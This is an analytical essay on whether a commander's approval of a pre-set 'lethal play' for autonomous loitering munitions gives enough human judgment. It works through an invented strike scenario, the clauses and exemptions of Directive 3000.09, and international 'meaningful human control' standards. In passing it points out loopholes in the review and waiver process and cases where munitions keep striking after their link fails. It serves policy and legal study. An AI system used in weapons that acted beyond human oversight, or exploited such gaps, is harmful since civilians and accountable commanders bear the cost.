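# Human judgment and the approval of lethal plays for autonomous weapons

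## What a commander approves when approving a lethal play

A play is a prepared, named plan with adjustable settings that a person selects and a team of uncrewed vehicles carries out. In a lethal play, the vehicles may use weapons. The commander who approves one authorizes a period of armed activity before it starts, and the vehicles' software then determines many of the details, including which objects to strike and when. Lawyers, officers and campaigners disagree about whether such an approval leaves enough of the decision to a person.

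Two standards dominate the argument. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Meaningful human control, the more common phrase in international debate, is a broader standard with several rival definitions that all require people to keep real control over the use of force.

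### The playbook idea

The word "play" comes from team sports. A quarterback in American football calls a play by a short name, and every teammate knows from practice roughly what to do. Christopher Miller, a researcher at Smart Information Flow Technologies, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman applied this idea to machines. They proposed delegation interfaces, which let a person assign a task to automation much as a manager assigns one to a subordinate.

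Staffing was a large part of the motive for the playbook interface. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) noted in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that each drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four to five human controllers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted one person to control five or more armed aircraft in simulation. Going from four people per aircraft to five aircraft per person is a twentyfold change, which is impossible if the operator has to steer each aircraft by hand.

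*A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes a basic procedure in which the person picks a play from a stored collection, adjusts its parameters and orders the robots to execute it. By picking a play, the person chooses a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, illustrates this with the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far downfield and the quarterback throws to one of them. Countless patterns of running and throwing would count as a Hail Mary, but a running play would not, even if it gained as much ground. The captain can narrow the range by telling four particular players which routes to run, but each added instruction takes some of the time that calling a play was supposed to save.

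Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes prototype planning software with an armed play named Airfield Denial. The user must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software already contains the rest of the outline (fly in, attack, fly out, perhaps suppress air defenses on the way) and can choose aircraft and routes if the user does not. It also reports when a plan is infeasible, such as when the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

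The target is on the list of things the person must supply. In the 2002 design, too, a person must tell the automation what to attack, though the automation may work out how to get there. But a designer can also write a play in which the person only describes a kind of target, and the vehicles search for objects that fit the description. Most of the controversy over lethal plays starts with this use of a description in place of a specific target.

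Some experimental evidence supports using plays to manage many vehicles. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual waypoints or both. The flexible interface improved performance. However, success meant getting the flag, and participants did not have to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

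### An invented example

The case below, called "the example play", is invented and does not describe any real operation or fielded system. The numbers are included only to make the argument concrete.

A commander wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers somewhere inside an area of 20 km². The commander has six loitering munitions, small uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area, dive on a target and are destroyed in the strike. The latest imagery dates from 05:30. The commander approves the play at 06:00, and it runs from 06:40 to 07:30. It permits at most four engagements (each is one use of a weapon against one target) and none within 500 m of either of two listed protected sites. The operator, who starts and watches the play, can abort it while the radio link holds.

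| Part of the play | Setting in the invented example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile (a description that a sensor can match) | Mobile rocket launchers | Which objects count as a match |
| Engagement area | 20 km² | Where each munition searches and strikes |
| Time window | 06:40 to 07:30 | The moment of each strike |
| Weapons | Six loitering munitions | Which munition strikes |
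| Limit on engagements | Four | How many to use, and whether two go to one launcher |
| Exclusions | 500 m around two listed sites | Everything near sites that nobody listed |
| Abort rule | Operator can abort while the link holds | Any strike after the link fails |

The settings rule out a fifth strike, a strike at 07:45 and a strike outside the boundary. The exclusions cover only a small part of the area. A circle of radius 500 m covers about 0.79 km², so two such circles, if they lie wholly inside the area and do not overlap, take up about 1.6 km², or 8 percent of it. Across the other 18.4 km², the play permits a strike on whatever the software matches to the profile. The exclusion rule does not protect an unlisted clinic, whose safety depends on the sensors, the behavior written into the munitions and the operator.

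Human teams fill gaps of this sort without noticing. Miller points out that no captain has to tell the players not to shoot the opposing side, because everyone shares rules that go far beyond the play. He calls this shared background the "backplane" and concedes that machines have had little of it, apart from built-in behaviors such as flying to a set point when the control signal fails. A commander who sends soldiers after a launcher can assume they will hold fire if the crew walks out with raised hands, but can assume the same of munitions only if somebody wrote that case into the software and the sensors can recognize it.

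### Five decisions, made at different times

People make at least five separate decisions about a lethal play, and the word "approval" tends to blur them together.

A play's writers first fix the target profile and decide which settings a commander may later change. Miller and colleagues separated this work, which needs a detailed interface and time to think, from the quick "play calling" that a busy person does in flight. Someone other than the writers should then review the play for the library, checking that the vehicles behave as described and deciding whether commanders may use it at all. Writers and reviewers may work months before the play is used. They can test the profile against many images of launchers and trucks, but they cannot know which village the munitions will fly over.

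Commanders apply knowledge of a particular place when they approve a play for a mission. In the invented example, the commander has the 05:30 imagery, knows why the launchers matter that morning, and sets the boundary, the window and the exclusions accordingly. The commander probably takes the target profile on trust. An operator must then start the play at 06:40, and may have newer information than the commander had or may simply press the button on schedule.

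Watching is the last of the five, and systems differ in what they let the operator do while watching. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, a US Air Force research system in which one operator calls plays for many vehicles and can change any part of a play while it runs. The operator of the example play can only abort it. The designers chose that limit, and if they let the operator change the play while it runs, the operator would have a much larger share of the judgment.

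Under target-by-target approval, a munition finds an object and transmits its picture, and a person approves or rejects a strike on that object. Four strikes take four decisions, each made with a current view of the target, whereas the example play has one decision at 06:00 that covers anything from no strikes to four. Target-by-target approval requires a working link at every strike and a person with attention to spare. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, an experiment with simulated drones, found that participants coped fairly well with three aircraft and had a harder time with more than six. Separate decisions can also be careless because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

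### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually classifies human involvement in autonomous weapons by the person's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot use force until a person decides that it should. With a human on the loop, it uses force on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it uses force on its own and either nobody can intervene or nobody is watching.

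Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The article also shows that the same weapon can fit either label, depending on its user's policy. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the aircraft can execute the whole mission while a person supervises. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on each potential target, which puts the person in the loop.

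The labels also change meaning between communities. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text, quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes "human in the loop" systems as those "in which a human initiates actions" and contrasts them with systems in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. Drone researchers instead draw the line by workload. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators are in the loop when they micromanage each aircraft and on the loop when they manage teams.

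All of the labels can therefore apply to the invented example. A human initiates the play at 06:40, so an official could call it "in the loop" on one reading of the doctrine. By the ordinary definition, the operator is on the loop, because the munitions strike without waiting for the operator's permission. If jamming cuts the radio at 07:05, the operator is out of the loop for the remaining 25 minutes, even though nobody has changed a setting. None of the labels shows what the approver knew at 06:00 or how narrowly the play described its targets, so a careful approval and a careless one would get the same label.

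### The rules an attack must meet

Whoever approves a play remains bound by the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the standard modern wording of the three rules that matter most here. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts the core of all three rules as binding on its forces.

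Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. They may attack a truck that carries a rocket launcher, but not a truck of the same size that carries drainpipes, even if the two look similar in sensor data.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Someone must also weigh civilian harm against military advantage, though the two are unlike, and the advantage of striking a launcher can change within the hour if the enemy is about to fire it or has just abandoned it.

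Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

All three rules apply to "an attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary without specifying its size. If the whole example play is a single attack, one judgment of proportionality at 06:00 might cover it. If each dive by a munition is an attack, the approver has judged up to four attacks before any munition has found its target.

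### The dispute

Some hold that people can exercise judgment in advance. Commanders have always relied on subordinates who act out of their sight and sometimes out of communication, and setting limits is itself a judgment about force. US policy leaves room for this view. Just Security notes that the "appropriate levels" standard does not require constant control of a weapon, and that the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the environment. There is also some precedent in Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s. Advocates add that waiting for a person to decide can mean losing the target or the battle. According to the revised targeting doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

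The opposing view is that a human must judge each use of force. Distinction and proportionality depend on the facts at a particular place and moment, and an approver at 06:00 cannot weigh the danger to a family whose car stops beside a launcher at 07:20. A human subordinate would see the car and reconsider, so the comparison with ordinary delegation fails when circumstances change after approval. Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, has insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons, and campaigners want meaningful human control as a stronger safeguard.

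A hypothetical case in Just Security challenges the view that a commander can exercise judgment in advance. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The drones could still hunt them individually within the same area, but the article says this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the commander's approval of a strike on the formation. Anyone who defends judgment in advance must say how much the situation can change before the approval no longer applies. The Harpy, which was built to find and hit radars without human approval, is a harder case for those who want a person to approve every strike. They must either condemn such weapons or explain why a radar differs from a tank.

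## What the Pentagon's directive asks of the approval

Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons. It contains no rule about plays and does not specify how long a commander's approval remains valid. Readers therefore have to work out how the weapons rules apply to a commander who approves six munitions at 06:00 and lets them hunt for targets until 07:30.

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012. The latest update dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. No published replacement had appeared by 4 December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

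### The clauses that bear on a play

The directive's central clause, on "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires designers to give people the opportunity to judge. A munition that lets a commander set the area, the time window, the exclusions and the number of strikes arguably meets this requirement, even if a tired commander accepts every default without reading. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 revision left this wording unchanged and that American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

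The directive also says that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the example play, this applies to both the commander and the operator. For the commander, appropriate care would presumably include asking how old the imagery is and what else in the area looks like a rocket launcher to a sensor, though the directive doesn't list such questions.

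The clause on time and place is the closest to the settings of a play. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area, and within other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If a munition in the example play spots a launcher at 07:29 but cannot reach it until 07:31, it must break off or get operator input. The limit of four engagements and the 500 m exclusions would probably count as "other" constraints.

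Scharre reads this clause as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, and notes that the 2012 version limited only time. But the clause sets no maximum, so a play that covers 2,000 km² for a week counts as bounded, as does one that covers 20 km² for 50 minutes. The reference to intentions is also weaker in practice than it looks, because software can check only the intentions that somebody has entered. Suppose the commander wants the launchers destroyed before they fire at a convoy due at 07:00. By 07:20 the convoy has passed and the reason for the attack may no longer apply, but a strike would still be within every setting.

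The 2023 text has no separate clause on lost communications and addresses them only indirectly. The 2012 version said that if the link failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms were not to select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The Department of Defense now lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Under the stop-or-ask rule, a munition that has lost its link cannot ask, so it must stop when it reaches one of its limits. But a strike at 07:15 on an object that matches the profile reaches no limit, so if jamming cuts the link at 07:05, nothing in the directive expressly requires the munitions to stop hunting. A designer could choose to build them to hold fire, and the department's reviewers could insist on it.

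The directive also requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules help the operator who watches from 06:40. But the commander may have approved the play from a briefing slide without ever seeing the interface, and the directive has no matching rule about what an approver must see.

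### Who selects the target

The most important question is how the directive classifies the weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If the commander approves "rocket launchers in this area", whether a person or a machine has selected the targets depends on what counts as a specific target group.

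A planner who wants the munitions classed as semi-autonomous can argue that the commander has already picked out a limited group of targets by type, place and time, since only so many launchers can be inside those 20 km² between 06:40 and 07:30. The munitions then only have to find them. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to find, track and identify potential targets and to time the shot. The category even includes some missiles that lock on to a target after launch, when the person who fired can no longer confirm what the seeker has found.

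The directive's glossary weakens this argument. It defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. The definition excludes any "general class of targets", such as rocket launchers, and any specific type, such as one model of tank. The directive also defines target selection as the identification of an individual target or a specific group for engagement. At 06:00 nobody has identified any launcher, though a munition may do so at 07:12.

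The directive counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous only if tactics maximize the probability that nothing is in the seeker's view except targets an operator has already selected. A crew that fires at a known ship and times the seeker to switch on near it meets this condition, but a commander doesn't meet it by sending munitions over 20 km² to see what is there.

Another reason to reject the planner's reading is that it would leave almost no weapons classed as autonomous. The directive requires every weapon it covers to keep to a timeframe and an area. If drawing a boundary around a class of objects made the class a specific group, almost any autonomous weapon that met this requirement would become semi-autonomous. The example play is therefore an autonomous use of force under the 2023 text, however carefully the commander approves it.

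The 2023 directive added a definition of "specific target group". Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the document, because the term had caused considerable confusion. Some of that confusion appears in *A human touch* (2016), a legal analysis of the 2012 version by Dan Saxon of Leiden University College. Saxon thought the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example was a long-range anti-ship missile that the United States called semi-autonomous, although it could fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The newer definition gives a better test for such a missile, which is semi-autonomous on a given flight if an operator has chosen a particular ship or flotilla, and autonomous if it picks any ship of a given type.

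Hard cases remain, mostly because targets move. Suppose the 05:30 imagery shows three launchers parked in an orchard, and the commander approves a strike on those three, which are a specific target group. By 06:40 one has left, and another of the same model has driven in from elsewhere. A munition that works by matching a profile cannot distinguish the new launcher from the one that left. The scattered tank formation in Just Security's hypothetical raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because by the time the weapons arrive, they may be able to identify the tanks only by type and not as the group the commander selected.

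Whether a weapon needs senior review depends more on what it can do than on what a commander selects on a given occasion. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. The loitering munitions in the example have such a mode, since they can run the example play. They would need senior review even if every commander so far had used them only against launchers shown in photographs.

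| Invented variation on the example | Classification under the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Commander selects three launchers in imagery; munitions have no mode for choosing others | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Commander selects the same three; munitions also have a mode for hunting by profile | Autonomous, because of that mode | Required |
| Commander approves any launcher in 20 km² | Autonomous | Required |
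| Supervised weapon shoots down rockets fired at a staffed base | Autonomous, but within an exemption for local defense | Not required |

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. These approvals are in addition to the ordinary process for buying weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon goes through only the ordinary process, though it must still satisfy the directive's rules on judgment, testing and care.

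At the first stage, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". For munitions that run plays, those processes would have to include writing the play, putting it in a library, and approving it for a mission. The officials must also verify that the weapon's selection logic and intended use account for risks to non-targets. Scharre singles out this requirement as an important addition, since much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need a completed legal review, evidence from realistic tests, adequate training, and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's environment and use.

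The directive requires a new review when a modified weapon differs substantially from the one officials approved in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures. This could matter a great deal for plays, which are meant to be varied. Changing the window from 50 minutes to 40 barely alters the weapon. But replacing "rocket launchers" with "trucks carrying ammunition" changes the target set, and moving the play from desert to a town changes the operating environment. Either change could take the munition outside its approval, although an officer who edits a play on a laptop might not think of it as modifying a weapon. Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region or a field such as special operations, must ensure that a weapon is used in a way consistent with its design, testing, training and approval.

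Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the reviews. An operator-supervised weapon that selects equipment and not people is exempt when it defends installations or crewed platforms against attacks that leave little time or come in overwhelming numbers, or when it defends uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, are also exempt. In the example play, the operator supervises for as long as the link holds, and the launchers are equipment even though a strike may kill their crews. But the play is for hunting launchers, not for defense, so it isn't exempt on any natural reading.

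A lawyer might still try to use the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Scharre noticed that this exemption is not explicitly limited to local defense and intercepting attacks, as the exemptions for protecting people are. If the launchers were threatening a group of uncrewed boats offshore, someone could describe hunting the launchers on land as "defending" the boats. The drafters almost certainly did not mean to exempt a long-range hunt, but the wording does not clearly exclude one.

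The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request a waiver together. In 2023 the drafters changed an "and" to an "or", and Scharre concludes that any one of the listed officials can now request it. The waiver covers only the senior reviews and their requirements. The judgment clause, the duty of care and the general testing rules still apply on paper, but the officials who would have checked compliance before fielding no longer have to.

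Outsiders know little about how the directive has worked in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. In January 2023 an official declined to tell civil society groups whether that had changed. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department still discloses little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. No public decision therefore shows what reviewers would accept as appropriate judgment over a munition that searches for targets matching a profile.

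### Whether judgment can come before the target appears

The US government gave its fullest defense of judgment in advance in a paper it submitted to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in August 2018. The paper treats "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. It also separates judgment over the use of force from manual control of the weapon. People exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and they can do that before it finds a target. The paper's best argument is that an operator with full control of a weapon exercises almost no judgment if they reflexively press a button to approve each strike the machine recommends.

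The Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats distinction and proportionality as obligations of persons, so the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. A munition may determine as a matter of fact whether an object matches a profile, but the commander remains responsible for deciding whether attacking such objects at that place and time is lawful. On this view, the commander in the example play makes that legal decision at 06:00. If the village is too crowded or the profile too loose for the commander to make a sound decision in advance, the commander must refuse or narrow the play.

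Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The United States replies that a single fixed level would suit few weapons. That is reasonable as far as it goes, because a rule that covers both a ship's missile defense and a tank-hunting drone has to be flexible. But a flexible rule can still list the factors that matter, and the directive lists only some of them. It covers time, area, training and risk to non-targets, but not how old the approver's information may be, how many strikes one approval may cover, or what change on the ground ends the approval. Those last three questions are the ones a play raises, so approvers most need guidance on them, and the word "appropriate" is least informative there.

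The group also criticizes the deletion of several references to "control" from the 2023 version. An official explained at a briefing that the word had raised questions about what control means and how it differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. In the example play, once jamming cuts the link at 07:05, the settings still reflect the commander's 06:00 judgment, but nobody can physically stop a strike. A government that asks for judgment can accept the remaining 25 minutes more easily than one that asks for control over each strike.

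The revised definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It therefore covers a strike on a truckload of drainpipes, as well as a strike on a real launcher that does unacceptable damage to the clinic next door. This makes Human Rights Watch's concern that the definition covers attacks on the wrong target but neglects other unintended harm less convincing. The standard of success is looser. Testers need only reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and the directive gives no figure for those levels.

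Saxon instead argues that the growing speed of autonomous technology, together with the pressure to gain a military advantage from it, will eventually make the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" ineffective and irrelevant. The commander in the example play has 40 minutes between approval and launch and could spend all of them checking, so speed is not a problem there. Saxon's argument is stronger for a headquarters that approves dozens of plays an hour because the enemy is doing the same. Each approval might then meet the directive's wording after only seconds of judgment, which is perhaps what Saxon means by irrelevance.

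### A compliant weapon and a careless approval

Most of the directive concerns what happens before a weapon reaches a commander. Reviewers examine designs, test results, training plans and intended uses, but not a commander's decision to send munitions over a particular area at a particular time.

Two commanders might use identical munitions and the same reviewed play. One studies the 05:30 imagery, notices a row of drainpipe trucks at a building site, and moves the boundary to exclude them. The other approves the play over the whole valley based on yesterday's briefing. The weapon complies with the directive in both cases. The second commander may well have breached the duty of appropriate care, and perhaps the law of war. The certificate from Washington shows only that the weapon gave a commander the means to exercise judgment, so it is not evidence for or against a breach.

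Conversely, a commander might make a careful and lawful decision to use a munition fielded under a waiver. The commander would be relying on test results that senior officials had not checked, and so would have to be more cautious about the target profile.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials described their project's requirements as not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The survey did not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09, some projects were at an early stage, and ten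 is a small share of more than 300. But the directive also relies on monitoring after fielding to catch changes that could cause failures. Without it, an approver may trust a target profile that worked in tests but has since stopped working.

### The update ordered in 2026

A Pentagon memo from January 2026 pushed the department to adopt AI faster, but it does not seem to have repealed the 2023 directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published in March, claimed that the memo had "apparently removed" the directive's human judgment requirement. Later that month, however, the Congressional Research Service still treated the directive as current policy, and in June NDTV described the requirement as in force.

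Officials and senators agreed, for different reasons, that the directive was out of date. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from fighting Iran. Planned spending explains some of the urgency. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) also reports that the administration wanted $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, more than 240 times its $225 million budget that year.

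The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews afterwards. Under the new text, the department is supposed to adopt AI deliberately and choose systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum neither repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor orders its removal.

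The memorandum's wider aims include eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and an official in a hurry could treat senior review as one. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". If the new directive applied that definition to every moment of a mission, a play that kept striking after its link failed would be hard to justify. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public may not see all the resulting rules.

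A week later, in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Marine Corps veteran, questioned whether 90 days left time for enough analysis (Gallego 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also wrote that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. In the example play, the adversary would learn what the target profile matches and park something that fits it beside a school. A commander who approves a description has no later chance to notice the trick, though the operator might see it in time to abort.

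The Joint Staff had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to NDTV, the passages on completely autonomous systems are in a new chapter on the future of targeting. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Commanders cannot pass that responsibility to the software, which is consistent with the US case for judgment in advance.

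A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, this assurance about current practice would exclude the example play, in which the munitions do both. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to always be in the loop, and its review process exists because the department expects to consider weapons that select targets themselves.

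*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends treating the AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. The kill chain here is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them wholesale. The CSIS proposal would matter for plays because the directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and someone could argue that planning software is exempt. Under the broader definition, reviewers would have to examine the software that stores and runs the play as well as the munition that carries it out.

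Congress has legislated mainly on what the department must disclose. The fiscal 2024 defense authorization act requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, even if the change is unpublished. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act also requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. None of these provisions sets a minimum level of human judgment for an attack. At the May hearing, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, argued that Congress should provide "left and right limits" on the technology and not leave the rules to private companies.

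The department is reorganizing its forces while the rules are unsettled. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the command is due to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027. Congress must authorize the command, and officials planned to discuss its acquisition powers with lawmakers by the end of December. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, but Special Operations Command is the only one it lists among the organizations that must design human judgment into their weapons. If the new command gains the power to develop its own weapons, the directive's overdue update will need to add it to that list.

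## International standards for human control over weapons

In international debate, the usual demand is for human control over weapons, and a commander's approval might satisfy Directive 3000.09 without meeting that demand. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued since 2013 about what counts as human control. Some of their definitions would allow the example play and others would forbid it.

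### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In April 2013, Article 36, a British organization that campaigns against weapons that harm civilians, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, bringing the phrase into the debate over autonomous weapons. The British government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control, but Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until the government said what kind of control it meant.

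A second paper, which the group wrote for diplomats that November, broke the idea into three parts. Those who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects, and the reasons for proposing a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The commander in the example play has some of this information at 06:00 but can't know why a munition will later pick one object over another.

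In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed a much stricter definition. It requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area, notice and react to changes since the planning stage, have time to deliberate about the target, and be able to abort quickly. The example play does not meet this standard even with a working link, because the commander approves it from imagery that is already half an hour old and the operator can only abort.

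Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a looser definition of meaningful human control in 2015. It requires informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure the action is lawful, and proper design, testing and training. It does not separately require an abort button, so a well-prepared play could meet it. Philosophers have since offered a third approach, in which control depends on whether a weapon's behavior tracks human reasons and whether its results trace back to a person who understood it.

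The choice of words has been one of the hardest parts of the negotiation for the governments that have to accept a text, but campaigners have worried less about it. Article 36 (2024) treated "meaningful human control" as equivalent to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", the phrase then under discussion at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) likewise called the characterization "more important than the specific term".

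### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

American diplomats have objected to "control" partly because existing law does not use it as a standard for weapons. At one session in Geneva, they called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that the law of armed conflict does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who monitor the talks. The diplomats added that states interpret such terms differently, and that combining "judgment" and "control" into one standard left even more room for disagreement. They wanted the talks to spell out the existing rules and the practical measures that help people follow them.

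The American case for judgment in advance also depends on distinguishing "judgment" from "control", because "control" suggests a continuing hold over a weapon after launch. Israel made this objection openly at the last session of the Geneva talks, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day's debate, records Israel's representative listing ways to exercise judgment without continuous supervision, and the list is close to a description of a lethal play: system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate.

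Panama considered human control central to the discussion, in part because it helps establish who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon results in a violation. Bangladesh feared that a reference to people exercising control "directly or indirectly" would let their involvement become remote or procedural. Singapore responded to a different proposal, which would have kept people able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. It pointed out that air defenses may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

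Britain suggested that the law requires a person to judge the expected effects of an attack, and that measures of control put that judgment into practice. On this account, the commander in the example play exercises judgment at 06:00, and the boundary, the time window and the limit of four engagements are the control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a similar view in the same debate. It said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

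Control over effects is a more useful test than either word alone because it depends on where the munitions will fly. If jamming cuts the link at 07:05 over empty desert, the commander may still have controlled the effects by choosing that location. The effects of the same settings would be much less certain over a valley with a village in it.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC, which promotes and helps to develop the law of armed conflict, published its main recommendations on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it asks for limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also asks for human supervisors who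 can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

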